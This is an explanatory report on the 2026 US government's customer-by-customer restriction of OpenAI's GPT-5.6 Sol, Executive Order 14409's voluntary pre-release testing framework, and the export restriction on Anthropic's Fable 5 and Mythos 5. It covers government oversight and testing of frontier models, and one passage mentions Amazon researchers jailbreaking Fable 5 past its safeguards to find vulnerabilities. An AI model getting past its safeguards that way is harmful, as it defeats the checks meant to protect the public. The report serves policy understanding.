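# The Trump administration's customer-by-customer approval of access to GPT-5.6 Sol

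## The request in outline, and what led to it

In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, to release its newest artificial intelligence (AI) model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of customers before making it generally available. OpenAI agreed, and opened the model to about 20 organisations on 26 June and to everyone on 9 July. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to employees that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" until the wider release. The White House disputes that it approved anything. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a "green light" for the general release, an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases.

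That reply was to a report about the general release and did not directly address the list of early customers. OpenAI described the list more softly in public than Altman did to staff. Its launch announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), described a group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", and a company can share a list without asking anyone to approve it. Yet Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) and an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), both described the customers as approved by the government. In all these accounts officials knew who the customers were, but it is unclear from them whether an official could remove a name. The Next Web noted that OpenAI did not publish the terms of the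 arrangement when the preview began.

"Trusted partner" here means an organisation with access to a model before its general release. The "limited preview" is the period from 26 June to 9 July, when only trusted partners could use GPT-5.6.

### The model, and why it worried officials

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 generation has three models, named by size. Sol is the flagship, Terra is a mid-priced model for everyday work, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI priced a million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one) at $30 for Sol, $15 for Terra and $6 for Luna. During the preview, partners could reach the models through OpenAI's programming interface, which lets customers build a model into their own software, and through Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI told users on a help page that ChatGPT did not offer GPT-5.6 in that period. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6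 models with new coding push* that the general release brought the models to ChatGPT as well.

The limit applied to all three sizes, even Terra, which OpenAI said performed about as well as GPT-5.5, a model it had been selling since April. But OpenAI reported strong gains on hacking tasks across the whole family as the models spent longer reasoning.

The government was concerned about hacking. All large programs contain mistakes, and some of these, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider crash a machine, read its data or take control of it. Defenders and attackers both begin by reading the code, looking for a suspicious spot, and building an input that triggers the fault to check that it is real. The defender then writes a correction (a patch), while the attacker turns the fault into an exploit, a working method of attack. Defenders can use exploits too, because a working exploit is good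 evidence that a flaw needs urgent repair. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report on the previous model, lists penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weak points), malware analysis and vulnerability research among the tasks that help defenders but can also enable harm.

Screening requests for signs of misuse is hard because defensive and offensive activity can look similar at first. OpenAI warned its preview customers that GPT-5.6's safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work for this reason. A list of vetted customers is one way around the problem, because access then depends on who is asking as well as what they ask for. It also gives defenders time to find and patch flaws, which are then much less useful to an attacker who gets the same model a month later.

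Customer-by-customer approval denies Sol to everyone who is not on the list, including many defenders. OpenAI raised this objection in its announcement and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. It also said that Sol was better at helping people find and fix vulnerabilities than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. OpenAI had a commercial interest in that judgement, though it conceded that benchmarks cannot capture every way of using the model.

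### How Washington came to review models

The administration had begun by removing rules of this kind. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI. The order had asked developers to run safety evaluations and report on models with potential military applications, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Weeks later, at a Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and said that building was the way to win the future.

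One part of the Biden-era arrangements survived, and it gave OpenAI a testing relationship with the government well before GPT-5.6. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements on safety research and testing with OpenAI and with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called them the first of their kind. Under Trump the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept working with both companies. In September 2025 OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* described the company's agreement as voluntary.

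A decision by Anthropic changed the administration's stance. On 7 April 2026 the company announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human steering. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to get from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine.

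As a precaution, Anthropic gave the model only to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It was talking to US officials about the model at the time, but it presented the restriction as its own decision. The government's request for a short list of early users came later.

OpenAI had a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives more permissive versions of its models to security professionals whose identities it has verified. On 7 May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a GPT-5.5 variant with fewer guardrails. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that the variant was for vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. Ordinary GPT-5.5 stayed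 on sale to everyone else.

The Mythos announcement caused alarm in Washington. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed the alarm on Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sacks said on a podcast that ABC News quoted that Amodei had come to the capital in April and "got everyone really worried", though Sacks acknowledged there was "some truth to it". By early May the White House was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models. Axios, citing the New York Times, reported that some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release.

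The difference between a first look and a veto matters to everything that followed, and it is partly legal. In *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, a podcast of 8 May, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to require vetting before release. Dean Ball had earlier advised the White House on AI policy.

### The testing agreements of May 2026

Meanwhile, on 5 May, CAISI announced voluntary testing agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers give CAISI their models before public release, often with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure capabilities that safeguards might otherwise block. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and the agreements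 allow testing in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The announcement mentions information sharing and "voluntary product improvements", but no power to delay a release or choose a developer's customers.

The same announcement said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, identified these as the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that the new terms reflected the Trump administration's priorities.

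OpenAI had just used that channel for GPT-5.5. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, wrote on LinkedIn that the company had given the government early access to the model for national security testing (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI provided GPT-5.5 to US for national security testing, executive said*). According to the GPT-5.5 system card, dated 23 April, CAISI received two versions, one representative of the model at launch and one that refused fewer requests, and tested biological and hacking abilities. GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on a set of practice hacking contests and on a test of finding vulnerabilities, but specialists who probed it by hand saw only a marginal increase over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI coding model. In biology, CAISI's tests did not indicate a broad increase in abilities that bear on national security. These are OpenAI's summaries of the government's findings.

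GPT-5.5 then went on general sale, but two months later GPT-5.6 did not. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because in May Axios had reported security testing that put GPT-5.5 nearly level with Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software bugs, and nobody asked for a customer list then. The comparison is loose, since by June "Mythos" could also mean the newer Mythos 5. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI and the administration ranked GPT-5.6 with that newer model.

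On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" ("the order"). It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for early government access to "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking-related abilities pass a classified threshold. Later that month a Commerce Department directive barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. GPT-5.6 was ready before the framework was finished, and in the meantime two White House offices, ONCD and OSTP, made the request to OpenAI.

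### The government bodies

Five agencies come up repeatedly in accounts of the episode and in the order.

- **ONCD**, the Office of the National Cyber Director, is the White House office for cybersecurity policy.
- **OSTP**, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, is the White House science office.
- **CAISI** is the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models.
- **NSA**, the National Security Agency, is the signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency within the Department of War, and its director sets the order's classified threshold.
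- **CISA**, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect civilian networks and critical infrastructure.

CAISI's director and name both changed after the preview. Chris Fall resigned as director in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026), which cites Reuters. In late September Trump officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The unit is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which later sources, such as Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), shorten to CAISSI.

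### Timeline, April to August 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and restricts it to selected organisations. |
| 23 April | OpenAI publishes its safety report on GPT-5.5, which CAISI had tested before launch. |
| 5 May | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. |
| 7 May | OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders. |
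| 2 June | Trump signs the order. |
| Mid-June | Anthropic takes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline after the Commerce Department's directive. |
| 24 June | Altman tells staff of the government's request and discusses GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. |
| 25 June | The Information and Axios report the request. |
| 26 June | The limited preview of GPT-5.6 begins with about 20 organisations. |
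| 7 July | OpenAI announces the date of the general release. |
| 9 July | General release of GPT-5.6. |
| 21 July | TechNews reports the resignation of CAISI's director. |
| 1 August | The order's 60-day deadline for designing the voluntary framework falls. |

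## The executive order of 2 June 2026, provision by provision

Trump signed the order on 2 June. He had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but called off the ceremony that day. Politico published the abandoned draft on 22 May, and *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) described the signed text as "nearly identical" to it. Most of the order concerns the government's own cyber defences. Section 3, on early access to AI models, is the part relevant to GPT-5.6.

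### The signing planned for 21 May

Officials from several departments spent weeks negotiating the draft, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). They disagreed about who should test models. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep the lead, the intelligence agencies also wanted to test them, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already running much of the government's response to Mythos. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one the Food and Drug Administration runs for medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, saying the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

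ONCD briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Reflection AI and others on the planned order, as Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*. OpenAI and Anthropic both indicated that they favoured voluntary vetting.

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. It cancelled the signing about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

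Press accounts agree that David Sacks had a large part in this. Sacks had stepped down in March as Trump's "AI and crypto czar" but still attended briefings on the order that week, where he reportedly indicated that he would not oppose the testing framework. He then told Trump that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing regime in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, citing Politico, reports that Sacks raised his concerns on Wednesday night, while Frazier and Rozenshtein describe a call on Thursday morning that one official said was made "unbeknownst to anybody".

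It is less clear whether Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, played any part. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that both men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, and Semafor wrote that they and Sacks persuaded the White House to drop the plan. Musk called a similar report false and wrote that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta gave the same account of Zuckerberg's conversation. Both denials appear in an AFP report, The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?*

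Trump may not have needed much persuading. A source told Axios that he "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted", using a dismissive word for people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) later attributed the second remark to Sacks, but Axios had not named its source. Gizmodo also repeated a more mundane explanation from Politico, that some of the chief executives could not come and would have sent more junior colleagues.

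### What changed before 2 June

Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, revived the order, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that their models would keep growing more powerful and that it could not put off an order forever. Officials worked through the weekend and met at the White House on Monday 1 June, with Sacks on the line. Trump approved a revised version that night because he felt enough of the industry accepted a 30-day window. Aides settled the final wording the next morning, and Trump signed it in private, as the Washington lobbying firm BGR noted.

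Gizmodo printed the draft in full. The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), makes two substantive changes to it. The draft let developers give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the signed order cut this to 30. Companies had pushed for 14, according to reports that AFP cited. The signed order also adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the responsible agencies must consult. The draft had named only the Director of NIST, the Commerce body that contains CAISI. BGR considered both changes notable, while the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine called the shorter window the only substantive difference.

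Neither change addressed Sacks's reported objection that a voluntary system would turn into a mandatory one. The bar on licensing had already appeared word for word in the May draft, so it cannot have been a concession to him. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and formerly counsel to Vice President Vance, suggested that Sacks "won the battle of delaying the executive order, but he lost the war".

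The window for early government access was at most 90 days in the May draft and is at most 30 days in the signed order, and participation is voluntary in both. Several reports made the draft sound stricter. Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) described a window of "at least 90 days", but the leaked text reads "up to". WIRED wrote that the draft would have required companies to provide access, and The Record called the 90 days "mandated".

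### Who must act and who is only consulted

Section 3 assigns the work to the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War (through the Director of the NSA) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (through the Director of CISA). They must consult several other officials. The order has a separate, shorter list of officials for deciding the threshold that makes a model "covered".

| Official | Role in section 3 as a whole | Role in setting the threshold |
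|---|---|---|
| Secretary of the Treasury | Must act | Not named |
| Secretary of War, through the Director of the NSA | Must act | The Director of the NSA decides |
| Secretary of Homeland Security, through the Director of CISA | Must act | The Director of CISA is consulted |
| White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director | Consulted | The National Cyber Director is consulted |
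| Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, who heads OSTP | Consulted | Consulted |
| Secretary of Commerce, through the Director of NIST | Consulted | Not named |

The order gives a consulting role to ONCD and OSTP, the two White House offices that made the request to OpenAI in June. It does not name CAISI, although CAISI had done most of the government's published testing of new models. Davis Wright Tremaine still expected CAISI to play a meaningful part, because so much of the government's technical expertise is there. But CAISI has limits as a tester of hacking ability. Kahn pointed out that its experts do not necessarily have access to classified information or the advanced cybersecurity skills found in parts of the national security establishment.

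The order gave the agencies 60 days to "develop and maintain" the tests and "design" the framework with AI developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives the deadline as 1 August. The order set no date for the framework to begin operating.

### The classified benchmark: section 3(a)

Section 3(a) calls for a classified benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, that measures "advanced cyber capabilities". It also calls for a threshold at which a model should count as a covered frontier model. Because the benchmark tests only hacking ability, a model that gave dangerous help with biological weapons but was poor at finding software flaws would not be covered.

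The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order does not define a covered frontier model any further. The public may never get a fuller definition, because the benchmark is secret. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Davis Wright Tremaine warned that a classified threshold leaves officials some discretion to widen or narrow the review without telling anyone outside government. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order "a step in the right direction" but had a similar concern about how the NSA's director would decide which models qualify.

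Section 3(a) also leaves unclear who decides whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. It tells the agencies to determine the threshold, then adds that "such a determination" belongs to the Director of the NSA. Read strictly, that phrase covers only setting the threshold. Under section 3(b)(i), developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model has crossed it. The NSA would be the natural body to answer, since it sets the threshold, but the text would also allow the agencies to give the task to someone else.

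### What a developer can do: section 3(b)

Section 3(b) describes the framework by listing what developers "would be able to" do. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) noted that the order does not compel companies to share information about their latest models.

Under section 3(b)(i), a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. The order sets no deadline for officials to reply and no procedure for designating a model whose developer never asks.

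Under 3(b)(ii), a developer can **give the government early access** to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The 30 days are counted back from the release date in the developer's own plan, and the clause doesn't let officials extend the period. The word "other" suggests that the drafters thought of the government as the first of the trusted partners. Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk (the danger that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks the model), intellectual property and nondisclosure.

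Under 3(b)(iii), the developer and the government together select the trusted partners, the organisations that get the model early. The stated aims are to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but the provision contains no criteria for choosing one hospital, bank or software company over another.

Lawyers read this last clause differently. BGR wrote that the government and the developer select the partners jointly, while WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) called the partners "government-selected". BGR's reading is closer to the text, since "collaborate" implies that both sides have a say. But the order has no rule for disagreements, so it is unclear whether an official can strike a name from a developer's list or a developer can keep one over an official's objection. The order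 also does not mention approving customers one at a time, the practice Altman described to OpenAI's staff.

Officials had already influenced one such list. By late May, according to press reports that Kahn cites, the White House had blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. Kahn called this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model.

The order also leaves open what happens if the government's tests go badly. Section 3(b) has no provision for a failed test, a delay or a required repair. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, reported before the planned May signing that the draft would postpone that question.

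### When the 30 days run

In the order, the 30-day period comes before a model's release to other trusted partners, and public release comes later still. Many accounts wrongly counted the 30 days from public release. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that companies would submit models up to 30 days before releasing them to the public. WIRED, The Record and the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* made the same mistake. The Council on Foreign Relations and the Congressional Research Service both described the timing correctly.

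To illustrate the difference with invented dates, suppose a developer has a new model nearly ready in February 2027 and decides to use every part of the framework.

| Invented date | Step | What the order fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | The developer asks whether the model is covered. | No deadline for an answer |
| 22 February | Officials reply that it is. | A classified threshold |
| 1 March | The government gets access. | At most 30 days before the partner release |
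| 31 March | Trusted partners get access. | Developer and government choose them together |
| 30 April | The developer releases the model to everyone. | Nothing |

In this example the government gets the model 60 days before the public and 30 days before any bank or software company. If the 30 days were counted back from public release instead, the government's access would begin on 31 March, the same day as the partners'. Officials would then have no time alone with the model, which the provision seems meant to give them.

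The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the developer could open the model to everyone on 2 April, after two days, or wait until October. A company that planned its release around a 30-day delay could therefore be badly wrong. GPT-5.6's partner stage lasted 13 days. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a note from the law firm Skadden by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, sets out the full sequence of government, partners and then public, and advises customers waiting for new models to prepare for delays.

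The government's access period can also be shorter than 30 days. A developer that handed over the model on 24 March, a week before the partner release, would still be within "up to 30 days". The May draft would have allowed access from 31 December 2026, and the 14-day period that companies wanted would have allowed it from 17 March.

Officials probably have to test the model before they can tell the developer on 22 February that it is covered, so they may already have it before the 30 days begin. The order does not specify whether those earlier days count toward the 30. Section 3(b)(ii) also assumes a partner stage, so a developer that wants to go straight from government testing to public release has no partner date to count back from.

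### Access for defenders: sections 2(c)(iii) and 2(d)

Section 2 contains another possible route to a covered model. It gives CISA 30 days, until 2 July, to issue directives and guidance that make cybersecurity tools easier to obtain. Under section 2(c)(iii), these tools can include covered frontier models "where appropriate". The recipients are federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals and community banks. Such organisations would struggle to get onto a short list of early customers by themselves. However, the threshold for a covered model was not due until 1 August, a month after CISA's deadline.

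Section 2(d) directs the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", also by 2 July, with companies taking part voluntarily. AI models can now find software flaws faster than people can fix them, and several organisations scanning the same program will file duplicate reports. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the scanning, check that reported flaws are real, decide which need fixing first and help distribute patches. Davis Wright Tremaine compared it to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos.

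A technology industry source questioned the choice of the Treasury, telling Axios in May that it was "not clear" what expertise the department had, since CISA and NIST usually lead such work. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributed the choice to the importance of protecting banks and to Bessent's activity since Mythos. It also questioned whether the right offices would be in charge, because ONCD and the defence and homeland security departments, which have much of the government's cyber expertise, only have to be consulted on the clearinghouse. Funding is also uncertain. The order relies on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury's budget request for fiscal year 2027 did not specifically include funds for a clearinghouse.

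### The bar on licensing: sections 3(c), 5(a) and 5(c)

In Section 3(c), the administration answers the charge that it was creating a licensing or preclearance requirement, meaning a rule that a company may not release a product until the government permits it. Nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models.

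This is a rule about how to read section 3. An official who cited section 3 as authority to require a developer to get permission before releasing a model would be wrong. But the clause does not prohibit licensing under some other law. Lennett wrote that the text "explicitly forbids" a system like the Food and Drug Administration's, which goes further than the wording. The White House fact sheet issued with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also broadened the clause slightly by presenting the bar as applying to the whole order rather than only to "this section". The difference has little practical effect, because no other section sets up a review of models before release.

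Section 5(a) makes the limit clearer by stating that nothing in the order impairs "the authority granted by law" to a department or its head. Executive orders routinely include this language, but here it means that the Commerce Department and other agencies kept any powers they already had over AI models. For example, if a statute lets a department restrict a certain kind of export, section 3(c) would not stop the department from using that statute on an AI model, because the authority would come from the statute, not section 3.

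Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States or its officials. A developer that felt pressured into a "voluntary" review, or a customer left off a list of trusted partners, therefore could not sue just because officials had departed from section 3. Either would need a claim under some other law.

The word "mandatory" also limits section 3(c), which does not address a company that agrees to wait for the government's approval, even if it agrees because it fears the consequences of refusing. Whether OpenAI's agreement over GPT-5.6 was meaningfully voluntary depends on facts outside the order's text.

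### What lawyers and former officials expected

Law firms mostly told clients to take the framework seriously, though joining was voluntary. Levi and colleagues found no penalty for staying out, but thought companies that did so might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity resources early or becoming trusted partners. They advised developers to assess their models' hacking abilities in advance and to consider whether staff would need security clearances. They also thought the framework could become the basis for more substantial oversight.

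Davis Wright Tremaine was more concerned about the review itself, and asked whether the government would use early access to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions from developers. This is plausible, because a company with a launch date has a strong reason to settle an official's objection quickly, even if the official has no power to enforce it. Cooksey thought the redraft had not removed the industry's fear that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

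Others expected the voluntary design to do too little. The Congressional Research Service said that dangerous models could escape review if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. Senator Bernie Sanders, quoted by Lennett, said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". By contrast, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order's voluntarism a "continuing fiction" and warned that such open-ended orders give officials more ways to control AI, including what models may say.

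Staffing was a further worry. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* reported that CISA had 2,200 staff, down from 3,400, and that CAISI had only 20 to 30 full-time employees. When the window was still 90 days, Frazier and Rozenshtein cited the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who had pointed to a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. Cutting the window to 30 days gets models to partners sooner but gives a small staff less time with each one.

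The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein had supported the May draft despite its drawbacks. Rozenshtein is a former Justice Department lawyer, and Frazier had earlier proposed a similar "kick the tires" period with Dean Ball, the former White House adviser. They accepted that letting officials use a secret NSA benchmark to help choose trusted partners would give them "a lever to pick winners and losers", and that organisations left off the list might be less prepared for new attacks. They still preferred this to having no settled process, in which case the government would get access to models through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. Ball had called that situation "opaque and essentially lawless". The signed order was meant to replace such arrangements with a standing framework, but it gave the agencies until 1 August to design one, and GPT-5.6 reached its first customers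 on 26 June.

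## The export restriction on Anthropic's models, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a private letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), this was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier AI model.

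### Relations before the launch

The administration and Anthropic had already fallen out over a Pentagon contract. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted to use the models for "any lawful purpose". When talks failed, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American business. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

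The restricted release of Mythos Preview in April improved matters for a while, until the two sides disagreed about who should have it. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on the Washington Post, report that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls over a foreign company of this kind, while a source close to Anthropic says Anthropic had revoked access without any such threat. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so the measure was under discussion before anyone had found a problem with that model.

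### 11 and 12 June

The immediate trigger came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and they told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

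Accounts of the events of 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without details. An official also complained to Fox Business that Anthropic had claimed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also cites a source close to the company, who said that there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users lost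 access at about 10 p.m.

Anthropic may have believed that it already had the government's approval. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters it had tested Fable 5 with the government and received approval to deploy it. A source close to the company had earlier told Axios only that Anthropic notified the government several times and that nobody objected. If the Axios account is right, officials had no earlier decision to reverse on 12 June.

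### How an is-informed letter works

An is-informed letter is a private notice to one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The Commerce Department sends it, usually through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Section 4813 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code (2021) requires the Commerce Secretary to maintain ways of informing people that they need a licence, either "individually by specific notice" or by amending a regulation or order. The notice itself creates the duty to get a licence, so the department doesn't have to publish a rule, and other companies may never hear of the notice.

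The department still needs a ground for sending such a notice. Lutnick cited two, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The first was 15 CFR 744.22, a BIS regulation that allows individual notices where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second was section 4817 of the 2018 Act, which covers emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

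Once the letter arrives, the company must get a licence before it exports the item. Under section 744.22, officials review applications with a presumption of denial. A person who wilfully exports without a licence faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties can reach $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

The process is fast because few people have to approve a letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that such letters, unlike licence applications, do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. He also said that this letter had no interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

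That answer fits the general power to send notices better than it fits section 4817, which applies to technology identified through an interagency process. The U.S. Code requires that process to include a public comment period. On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent a letter asking whether the department had followed the required process, what authority it had to bypass it if not, and whether other developers would get similar notices (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

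### Why Americans lost access too

Under the 2018 Act, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups. Lutnick's letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a licence for transfers to any foreign person "wherever located". In a podcast interview in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), Chris McGuire, who worked on technology controls in the Biden administration, said the administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed-export rule because of the effect on American business.

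The restriction took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Business customers made this harder because they build models into internal tools that pass requests along automatically, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Suppose an Ohio hospital uses Fable 5 through its own software and one of its 40 programmers is an Indian citizen on a work visa. Anthropic might see only the hospital's account, but on the government's reading each request from that programmer could be an unlicensed export. Blocking foreign addresses would not solve this. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom needed the models for their work.

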